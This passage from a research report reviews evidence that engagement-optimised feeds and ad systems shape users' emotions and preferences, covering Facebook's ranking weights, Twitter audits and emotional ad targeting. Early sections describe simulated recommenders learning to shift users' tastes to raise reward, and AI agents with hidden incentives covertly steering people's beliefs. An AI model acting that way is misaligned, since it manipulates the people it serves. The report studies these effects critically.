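Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing users a topic increases their interest in it, and users who don't like what they see gradually stop coming. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. The audience typically ended up as a single type of user. They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused.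 This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose letting the system keep optimising over the long term but penalising it for changing users' tastes. They first train a model on past interactions to predict how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender, so that a company could check for such changes before launch. They then score each recommendation against three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the system had shown them items at random. A system that has changed a user's tastes to fit its content scores well on the first and badly on the other two. The penalised versions optimise all three scores together.

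| System | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement than the one-step system, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. Both systems shifted users' tastes in the same direction, the long-horizon system more strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but for the long-horizon system it was 30 per cent, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

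The penalty is also conceptually weak because it treats a person's original tastes, and those she would develop from random items, as safe, though a random feed may have effects of its own. It would also discourage a system from helping someone discover a new interest, such as cricket. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a related problem with rewarding a system according to a fixed model of a user's past tastes. If a user who had little interest in politics becomes interested for her own reasons, the system will keep showing her very little of it.

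### From simulated users to real ones

All three studies used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the rules by which those users changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also deliberately chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The simulations date from 2020 to 2022 and use small models. They show that ordinary training methods can produce systems that shape users when doing so increases their reward. How often shaping would increase reward on a real platform, and by how much, depends on how easily real people change.

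There is some evidence that the conditions exist outside simulations. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite studies in which changes to a recommender affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences, and they note that several large platforms have worked on reinforcement learning for long-term metrics. One original motive for that work was to reduce clickbait, but it may have created an incentive to shape users. A system optimising for long-term metrics could also exploit the habit formation that Allcott and colleagues measured.

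More recent work focuses on conversational AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. It cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in people's beliefs during everyday requests for advice. These experiments show that software can shift people's beliefs when it is designed to, but not that a feed learns to do so without being designed to, or that the changes last.

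A more direct test would randomly assign people to one-step or long-horizon ranking for several months, then show both groups the same random mix of posts and compare what they click on. Since the feeds would no longer differ, a lasting gap between the groups would suggest that the people themselves had changed, provided the researchers also followed up those who had quit. Researchers would still have to decide whether any change was harmful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The second answer may be unreliable, because a system that has changed what people want may also have changed what they approve of.

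## Evidence that engagement ranking favours emotional content

Most experiments on real feeds are too short to detect the gradual shaping seen in the simulations. They can test whether emotional content draws more engagement, whether ranking systems amplify it, and whether seeing it changes how people feel. Evidence of one of these effects does not establish the others.

### Negative headlines and clicks

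Between January 2013 and April 2015, the website Upworthy, a pioneer of clickbait, ran thousands of experiments on its headlines. Editors commonly wrote 25 headlines for a story and showed the most promising ones at random to different visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used word lists to count the positive and negative words in 53,699 of these headlines, from 12,448 experiments. The headlines in each experiment all led to the same story, so differences in clicks reflect the wording rather than the subject.

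In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These changes are relative to an average click-through rate of 1.39 per cent, so 10,000 showings would bring 139 clicks, and one more negative word would raise that to about 142. Other differences in wording can matter far more. In one of the published examples, two headlines for the same story had click rates of 0.92 and 0.21 per cent. The effect of one negative word is small, but Robertson and colleagues could measure it because they had 205 million showings, and a click model trained on a large platform's log can learn it for the same reason.

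The results for particular emotions only partly matched the researchers' predictions. Sad words raised clicks and joyful words lowered them, as expected, but words expressing fear unexpectedly lowered clicks. The result for anger was inconclusive, although an exploratory analysis linked outrage, which the researchers treated as a compound emotion, to more clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing than for clicking, because sharing is public and clicking is private. If so, the emotions a feed favours will depend on which behaviour its formula counts.

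This evidence is more than ten years old, and Upworthy's later headlines drew fewer clicks than its early ones, perhaps because readers had tired of the style. The evidence also concerns headlines that editors wrote and tested one story at a time. A feed chooses among posts on every subject from hundreds of accounts, so researchers have to study its output directly.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

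*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One feed was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen for the user, which a browser extension recorded. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The comparison was meant to isolate the effect of the ranking, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking.

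Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions its author expressed, what emotions they felt reading it, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether it expressed animosity towards the other political side, which the researchers call the *out-group*. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

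| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
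| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 puts the average ranked tweet at about the 68th percentile for anger in the chronological feed. A difference of 0.24 puts it at about the 59th.

In the survey by Milli and colleagues, readers felt more of all four emotions, including happiness, when shown the ranked feed. The ranking therefore seems to have favoured emotional tweets in general, and angry ones by far the most. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that a pleasant feed brings people back.

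The last two rows of the table show that users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, which is some evidence for engagement as a proxy, but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. At least for politics, then, use and stated wishes diverged, as expected under the model of a user with two selves.

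Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what people said they wanted, keeping the ten tweets each user wanted most from the twenty or so that user had rated. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Survey answers are also a proxy, and in this case ranking by them favoured one-sided feeds. However, the pool of twenty tweets was very small and may have contained few civil posts from political opponents.

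The audit has other limits. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet, which people don't normally do when reading a feed. The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking, because people who had learned what the ranking rewarded wrote the tweets in both feeds.

Twitter became X in July 2023, and the audit can't show how much angry content is in X's feed now. But X was still ranking posts by predicted engagement when Moehring and colleagues described it in 2025.

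### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Facebook tried to move away from one flawed proxy, but the next also caused problems. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour interactions between friends and family over passive viewing, especially of video, because research had found passive viewing worse for well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes a second, less publicised motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

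The company called its new measure *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN article by Metz, describes how staff chose the weights in little more than a month. They based them on a survey that asked over 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful, and on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving them.

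In Facebook's early 2018 scoring system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" 5 points, and a longer comment 30 points. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

In an invented example, a set of holiday photos gets 60 likes and two long comments from friends, whose interactions count in full, so it earns 60 + 2 × 30 = 120 points. A quarrel about parking in a neighbourhood group gets 5 likes, 6 angry reactions and 12 long comments. Interactions from group members count for half, so it earns (5 + 6 × 5 + 12 × 30) × 0.5 = 197.5 points. The formula included a comment's length but not whether it was kind or insulting.

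The change largely worked by the company's own measures. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted, while Metz cites an internal note from 2019 that lists time in the feed among the gains. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse.

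Publishers and political parties noticed that the new formula rewarded divisive and negative posts. The head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while its videos and articles about animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent. According to Facebook's researchers, Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

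Some of these witnesses had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer not to take responsibility for its own tone. An internal Facebook memo from November 2018 gives their complaints some support. It found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This correlation may not be causal, since a provocative article could attract both clicks and angry comments. The parties' behaviour is close to the adversarial type of Goodhart effect.

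Facebook's staff proposed several remedies. One was to remove a boost for posts that were predicted to be reshared in long chains. Early tests on civic and health information had reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. According to a memo by the head of the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for users' well-being, and now a remedy for MSI's side effects could be rejected because it lowered MSI.

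*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, traces how Facebook changed the weight its ranking gave to angry reactions. Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes from 2017 and as four from 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Proposals to lower the weight of anger failed that year, partly because they required managers to value some emotions above others. In 2020 the company cut all emoji reactions to 1.5 likes. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

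Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity didn't change. At least by 2020, the points for anger seem to have brought Facebook little of the engagement meant to justify them.

The libertarian magazine Reason (2021) objected that press coverage was incomplete. Facebook gave "love" the same extra weight as "angry", and users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". The objection has some merit. Users also clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three buttons. Long comments, at 30 points each, may have done more to promote arguments. But angry reactions could still have had a large effect on particular posts, because Facebook's researchers found them concentrated on the posts that most worried the researchers.

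It is harder to say whether the 2018 change affected people's attitudes. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) uses surveys from Italy and the United States to examine attitudes before and after the change, and concludes that it contributed to more extreme political views and more *affective polarisation*, which means dislike of people on the other political side. But Facebook didn't assign the change at random, and the attitudes of people who get their opinions online may have been diverging from everyone else's for other reasons. A Facebook spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed.

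Facebook no longer uses the 2018 points in their original form. The weight on anger was still zero in October 2021, and by then the company was expanding tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts.

### From the feed to people's feelings

A ranking that favours angry posts does not necessarily make people angrier, since they may scroll past them unmoved. Facebook tested the effect of emotional posts in a 2012 experiment, published in 2014. For one week it showed nearly 700,000 users fewer positive or fewer negative posts from their friends, and counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

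People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The researchers called this *emotional contagion*, but the largest effects were only about 0.02 standard deviations. Words are also an indirect sign of mood, because someone whose friends seem gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact.

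The experiment became notorious more for the lack of consent than for these results. Facebook hadn't asked the users and relied on the data policy they had accepted when they joined. Critics argued that accepting such a policy is not informed consent to an experiment on one's emotions, and the journal that published the paper later printed an expression of concern. Defenders pointed out that platforms constantly test changes to their feeds without asking anyone.

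Later researchers recruited volunteers and asked them how they felt. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a preprint of a paper published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model scored political posts on eight features, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and classed a post as hostile if it showed at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

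For a week, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added extra ones to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Occasionally, a short survey appeared just after the place where a hostile post appeared or would have appeared.

Moving hostile posts down lowered anger by about 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and sadness by about 4. Adding hostile posts raised both by similar amounts. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. Emotions did not differ significantly in a survey after the experiment, so the effect on mood was probably brief. Feelings about the other party still differed in that survey, by 2 to 2.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth. They were warmer when hostile posts had been moved down and colder when hostile posts had been added.

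A brief effect can still matter on a platform that sells advertising, because an angry user may see the next ad within seconds. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, which is relevant to definitions of manipulation that require hidden influence.

Piccardi and colleagues changed the content of the feed directly, so they didn't test whether engagement ranking favours hostile posts. Their evidence on that point is mixed, since political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

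Experiments that switch ranking off altogether have mostly found no lasting effects on how people feel about political opponents. In the best known, academics worked with Meta to test chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. The chronological feeds reduced use and greatly changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, also left polarisation unchanged.

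*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 in which researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

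Ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that turns ranking off for people who have used it for years can therefore miss the effects it has already had. But Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation or well-being from turning ranking either on or off, so their results don't support the claim that ranking makes people dislike their opponents or feel worse.

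The longest experiment had similar results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months, from before the 2024 American election until early 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Some of these promoted posts showing compassion or reasoning, one also demoted insults and moral outrage, and another added news from credible sources.

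Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and had no effect on well-being. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with the feeds that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The feed that demoted insults and outrage reduced polarisation without significantly worsening participants' experiences. The effects might have been larger if the extension had also worked on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

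These null results count against the idea that a feed's ranking, by itself, has large and lasting effects on people's emotional lives. They conflict less with the findings of Milli and Piccardi than they seem to, because a feed can make someone angry for a minute without changing how she answers a general question about her life a month later. An experiment on scattered individuals also cannot measure the change that the Polish party described to Facebook's researchers. If everyone's ranking rewards attacks, parties write more of them, and the control group sees them too.

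### What a less toxic feed costs the platform

If anger keeps people scrolling, a platform should lose money by removing it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, before Twitter became X. They recruited 742 people who used social media heavily on desktop computers. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from one of the experiment's two arms. The extension hid a post, comment or reply if it estimated that more than three in ten people would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. It hid about 7 per cent of what users in that arm would otherwise have seen.

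Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 per cent. Users saw 2.3 fewer ads a day there (27 per cent) and 0.5 fewer on Twitter (6 per cent). At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand showings, Facebook lost about 65 cents per person over the six weeks. Across billions of users, that would be a large sum, if the result holds for all of them and advertisers don't pay more to appear in a more civil feed.

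Treated users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. A platform that reduces toxic content when its competitors do not may therefore lose some of its users' attention to them. Treated users' posts and comments became 30 per cent less toxic on Facebook and 25 per cent less toxic on Twitter, so some of the benefit extends to people outside the treated group.

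Other experiments suggest that the effect on engagement depends on the platform and the method. In the experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, though a larger study might detect a small one. Facebook found no loss of activity in its own data when it stopped counting angry reactions. These three changes mostly reordered, replaced or added posts, whereas Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid posts, which may have left people with less to read.

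A shorter feed probably isn't the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed some participants more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers attribute this to curiosity.

The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts in future. There was only suggestive evidence that participants wanted more for reading a hateful post than a neutral one. They wanted no more for a post that was merely profane, and found it more entertaining than a similar post without the swearing. A ranking model that counts opening the comments as a sign of interest would treat hateful and profane posts alike.

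## Evidence of emotional targeting and harmful delivery in advertising

Advertising platforms are accused of detecting when people are in a bad mood and selling advertisers the chance to target them, which is more serious than a feed unintentionally putting someone in a bad mood. To prove this accusation, an investigator would have to show that a platform could infer how someone felt, that it offered this information to advertisers, that it delivered ads on that basis, and that the ads affected the people who saw them. In public debate, people often treat proof of the first step as proof of all four.

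An ad system could also exploit people's moods without any such offer if its ranking model learned which ads draw clicks from people who feel low.

### The leaked document of 2017

According to The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (1 May 2017), two of Facebook's senior Australian executives wrote a 23-page document, marked "Confidential: Internal Only", for one of Australia's four largest banks. The document covered 6.4 million young people in Australia and New Zealand: 1.9 million high-school pupils with an average age of 16, 1.5 million students averaging 21, and 3 million young workers averaging 26.

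The Australian reported that Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and online activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook executives described "moments when young people need a confidence boost", and listed themes such as body confidence and losing weight. They also described a weekly pattern: "Monday-Thursday is about building confidence; the weekend is for broadcasting achievements."

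Facebook first apologised to The Australian and announced an investigation into a "process failure". The newspaper took this as an admission that targeting children in this way was wrong, but in the sentences it quoted, Facebook admitted only that the research had skipped a required review. The company then published a firmer reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), stating that "Facebook does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state." It said that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads. It didn't dispute that an advertiser had received the research.

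The document and the denial could both be accurate. Suppose Facebook found from its data that 16-year-olds feel least confident on Monday evenings. A bank could then use ordinary age and time settings to show them ads on those evenings. The bank would be timing its ads to a mood that Facebook had measured, but Facebook would not have labelled any individual as insecure, and its statement about tools would still be true.

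The document is therefore good evidence that Facebook inferred emotions, at least across large groups, and presented the results to an advertiser. The newspaper also described real-time detection, which would be more useful for picking out individuals, but the passages it quoted don't show that advertisers could reach a particular teenager when they felt low. The newspaper did not report that the bank ever ran a campaign based on the research.

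New Zealand's advertising regulator told the public broadcaster RNZ that it considers where ads appear, especially when companies advertise weight-loss products to young people. It advised anyone with concerns to take a screenshot and complain (*What's on your mind?*, 2017). However, a screenshot doesn't show why the system chose that person or moment for the ad.

When Facebook introduced emoji reactions in February 2016, it said it would count all of them, even the angry one, as likes when placing ads, and decide later whether to weight them differently. One advertising executive told Fortune (2016) that if he were Hillary Clinton, he would be thrilled to target people who couldn't stand Donald Trump. His comment shows there was already demand for emotional targeting.

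### Wynn-Williams's testimony and the staff messages

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017. In April 2025, shortly after publishing a memoir, she testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) records her saying that Facebook could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless, helpless or like a failure, and that it shared this information with advertisers. She said that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, that was a good time to try to sell her a beauty product.

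In her later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), Wynn-Williams called such targeting "widespread throughout my years at Meta" and said the company had sold access to emotionally fragile teenagers. The documents she cited give these claims only weak support. One is marketing research from 2016 that advised brands on how to "tap into emotions", which advertisers have always tried to do. Another is a patent application for inferring personality from what people write and do on a social network. It covers emotional stability, a lasting trait rather than a passing mood, and companies often patent things they never build. She didn't identify a campaign, an advertiser or an ad that Facebook had delivered because a teenager felt low.

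Wynn-Williams was well placed to hear executives discuss the matter, but she worked in policy and had less reason to see how the ad system chose an audience. Part of her account is also hard to reconcile with the ordinary auction, in which the platform predicts each person's response itself and has no need to tell an advertiser that a girl has deleted a selfie. Facebook could have shared that information through a special targeting option, or briefed advertisers about groups, as it briefed the bank. Her answers don't make clear which she meant.

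The most informative new evidence comes from messages between Facebook employees, which Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. In an exchange about how to respond to The Australian, Joel Kaplan, vice president for public policy, asked whether it was true that "we can't confirm that we don't target on the basis of insecurity" or of how someone was feeling. "That's correct, unfortunately," replied Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer. In another exchange, an employee reported seeing a research topic about young mothers' emotional state, and saw a "slippery slope" because there was some level of behavioural targeting (Grassley, 2025).

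Sherman may have known of targeting based on insecurity. Or he may have known only that the system targeted people by their behaviour and that behaviour reflects mood, so nobody could honestly rule out such targeting. The remark about a slippery slope fits the second explanation slightly better. Either way, Facebook's staff were less confident in private than the company was in public. But the messages don't confirm the practice, and they don't identify any ad.

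According to the hearing transcript, Senator Richard Blumenthal went further, saying that a document Wynn-Williams had supplied showed Facebook's advertising division "developing tools to target teens that were insecure and depressed". Such a document would be the best evidence so far of a product, or at least a planned one. But Blumenthal didn't quote it, and the messages in Grassley's letter don't mention such tools.

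*Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* (Bellens, 2025) reports that Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and pointed to its 2017 statement. However, in a press release reprinted in The Highland County Press as *Senators demand answers on Meta’s targeting of children*, Grassley and two colleagues said that Meta had not questioned the accuracy of the messages.

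The senators had by then obtained a draft presentation of Facebook's *Global Youth Study* from 2014. The study examined 1,000 people aged 13 to 24, partly to find out which emotional triggers make young people share material from brands. Its intended audience included brands, advertising agencies and Facebook's own sales staff, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025). The senators argued that this appeared to contradict Facebook's denial. The study shows that the company researched young people's emotions for the benefit of advertisers well before the Australian leak. But it was market research, and advertisers couldn't use it to identify which individual teenagers were sad.

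Meta still hadn't answered fully when Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote again in March. Grassley repeated the complaint in May in a *Prepared Statement* (2026) for a hearing. In July, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) announced that he was again seeking a response about targeted ads, but in the letter he asked for a full answer only to his separate letter about whistleblowers. Meta's failure to answer is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing thousands of lawsuits has reasons to withhold records regardless of what they contain.

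Those lawsuits have made other internal documents public. A 2016 email describing Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent" became an exhibit in a 2026 federal trial in Oakland, according to *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, an article in The Next Web. In their March letter, Grassley and colleagues also cite a plaintiffs' brief about a 2019 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook and Instagram for a week reportedly showed lower rates of anxiety, depression and loneliness.

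This material is relevant to Meta's motives and to the effects of using its apps. None of it concerns ads targeted by users' emotional state, so it neither confirms nor weakens Wynn-Williams's account of such targeting.

### Emotions sold openly

The New York Times has openly sold advertisers space beside articles likely to evoke a chosen emotion. Its data scientists asked readers how particular articles made them feel, then trained a model on the answers to predict how new articles would make readers feel. Spangher (2018), who worked on the project, reported in *How Does This Article Make You Feel?* that ads performed significantly better on articles that ranked high for emotions such as love, sadness and fear.

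This is much better evidence of delivery than anything in the Facebook documents, because the publisher described the product itself. But the model predicts how an article will make a typical reader feel and needs no information about the person reading it, so a grieving reader and a bored one see the same ad beside the same sad story. The practice resembles placing a perfume ad in the middle of a romantic film. The reported result also covers only how well the ads performed, not whether readers were glad of what they bought. The articles differed in subject as well as emotion, so emotion alone may not explain the better performance.

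### Ads matched to personality

Researchers have tested whether ads work better when they suit the viewer's psychology. The best-known experiments, in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), matched ads to personality rather than mood. Facebook didn't let advertisers target introverts directly, so the researchers used an earlier data set in which volunteers had taken a personality test and shared their Facebook likes. From this they identified pages typically liked by introverts, extraverts, or people with high or low openness to new experiences, and aimed ads at people who had liked those pages.

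In the first experiment, the researchers wrote two sets of ads for a beauty retailer. The extraverted ads showed women enjoying themselves in company, and the introverted ads showed a woman on her own. They showed each set to both extraverted and introverted audiences. In the second experiment, they used the same design for openness, with ads for a crossword app. In the third, they wrote an ad for a puzzle game to suit an introverted audience and compared it with the game's standard ad.

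| Product | Trait | People reached | Purchases or installs | Effect of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Extraversion | 3.1 million | 390 | Purchases × 1.54, no clear effect on clicks |
| Crossword app | Openness | 84,000 | 500 | Clicks × 1.38, installs × 1.31 |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,000 | 1,837 | Clicks × 1.3, installs × 1.2 |

Purchases rose by 54 per cent, but only about one person in 8,000 bought anything from the beauty retailer. Matching could therefore be profitable for an advertiser while influencing almost no one. The first experiment is another example of clicks failing as a proxy, since matching raised purchases without clearly changing the number of clicks.

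Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. The original researchers chose the two audiences, but Facebook's delivery system determined which members of each audience saw which ad. This selection wasn't random, so the people who saw a matched ad may have differed from those who saw a mismatched one.

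An invented example shows how this could produce a false result. Suppose half of an extraverted audience regularly buys beauty products online and half doesn't. Regular buyers make 4 purchases per 10,000 showings and the others make 1, whichever ad they see, so the wording has no effect. If 80 per cent of the extraverted ad's showings happen to go to regular buyers, that ad will bring 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 purchases per 10,000 showings. If the introverted ad's showings are split evenly between the two groups, it will bring 2.5. The matched ad then appears to work 36 per cent better, but only because more of its showings went to regular buyers.

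Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results, and the design of the first two experiments gives them some support. Matching helped in both audiences, so optimisation could explain the results only if the system sent the better customers to the extraverted ad in one audience and to the introverted ad in the other. A general tendency to favour one ad couldn't do that, but the system might if it learned which kinds of people respond to each picture, because it would then find the most responsive people for each ad within each audience.

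Braun and Schwartz (2025) show in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong* that this difficulty, which they call *divergent delivery*, extends well beyond personality. When an advertiser compares two ads using a platform's own tool, the platform shows each ad to a different, optimised mix of users. The result combines the effects of the ad and the audience, and can make the less persuasive ad look better. Gordon and colleagues' experiments avoided this problem by using a random control group.

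The experiments show that an ad and a delivery system together can get more purchases from a matched audience, but not how much of the gain came from the psychology of the message. They also don't show what would happen if an advertiser matched ads to a passing state such as loneliness, which may be easier to exploit than a stable trait but is harder to detect in time.

This is hardly reassuring for users if the critics are right that the delivery system found the people most likely to respond, without anyone specifying what those people had in common.

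### Delivery without a targeting request

Suppose a lender wants to advertise a high-interest loan to every adult in a city and bids $1 a click. An ad needs a score of about 0.02 to win a slot. The model predicts a click rate of 0.5 per cent for most people, so the ad scores 0.005 and loses. But one person in twenty has recently behaved much like people who clicked on loan ads. The model predicts a click rate of 4 per cent for them, so the ad scores 0.04 and wins.

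The platform therefore shows the ad almost entirely to 5 per cent of the city, many of whom are probably short of money. The lender asked to reach everyone and may never learn who saw the ad, because its report shows only totals. No one at the platform has to know either. The ad could also go mostly to people in a particular mood, if late-night scrolling or watching a run of sad videos predicted clicks on it.

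Researchers can test part of this mechanism by buying ads themselves. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues placed job ads on Facebook and requested the same audience for each. Facebook delivered the lumber industry ads to an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, the supermarket cashier ads to one that was 85 per cent female, and the taxi company ads to one that was 75 per cent Black.

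Competition could explain some of this. If other advertisers bid more to reach women, for example, an ad with a low bid will tend to reach men. To test for other causes, the researchers made some ad images almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Facebook continued to deliver the ads unevenly. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have been analysing the images automatically and predicting who would find them relevant.

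In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested whether differences in qualifications explain the skewed delivery of job ads. They compared ads for jobs with similar requirements but different existing workforces, such as delivery drivers for a pizza chain, who are mostly men, and for a grocery service, who are more often women. Facebook's delivery still followed the existing imbalance but LinkedIn's did not, which suggests that skewed delivery isn't an inevitable result of ranking ads by machine learning.

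These audits examined gender and race because researchers could measure them. Facebook reports the gender and location of an ad's audience, but not their mood. The audits show that delivery can depend on characteristics the advertiser never requested. It is reasonable to guess that mood is one of them, but nobody has tested that in this way.

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) examines who receives the ads that people would rather not see. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues recruited 132 Facebook users, collected more than 32,000 of their ads over three months, and asked participants what they thought of them. They identified four problematic categories: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads on sensitive subjects such as weight loss, and ads that Facebook's rules appeared to prohibit.

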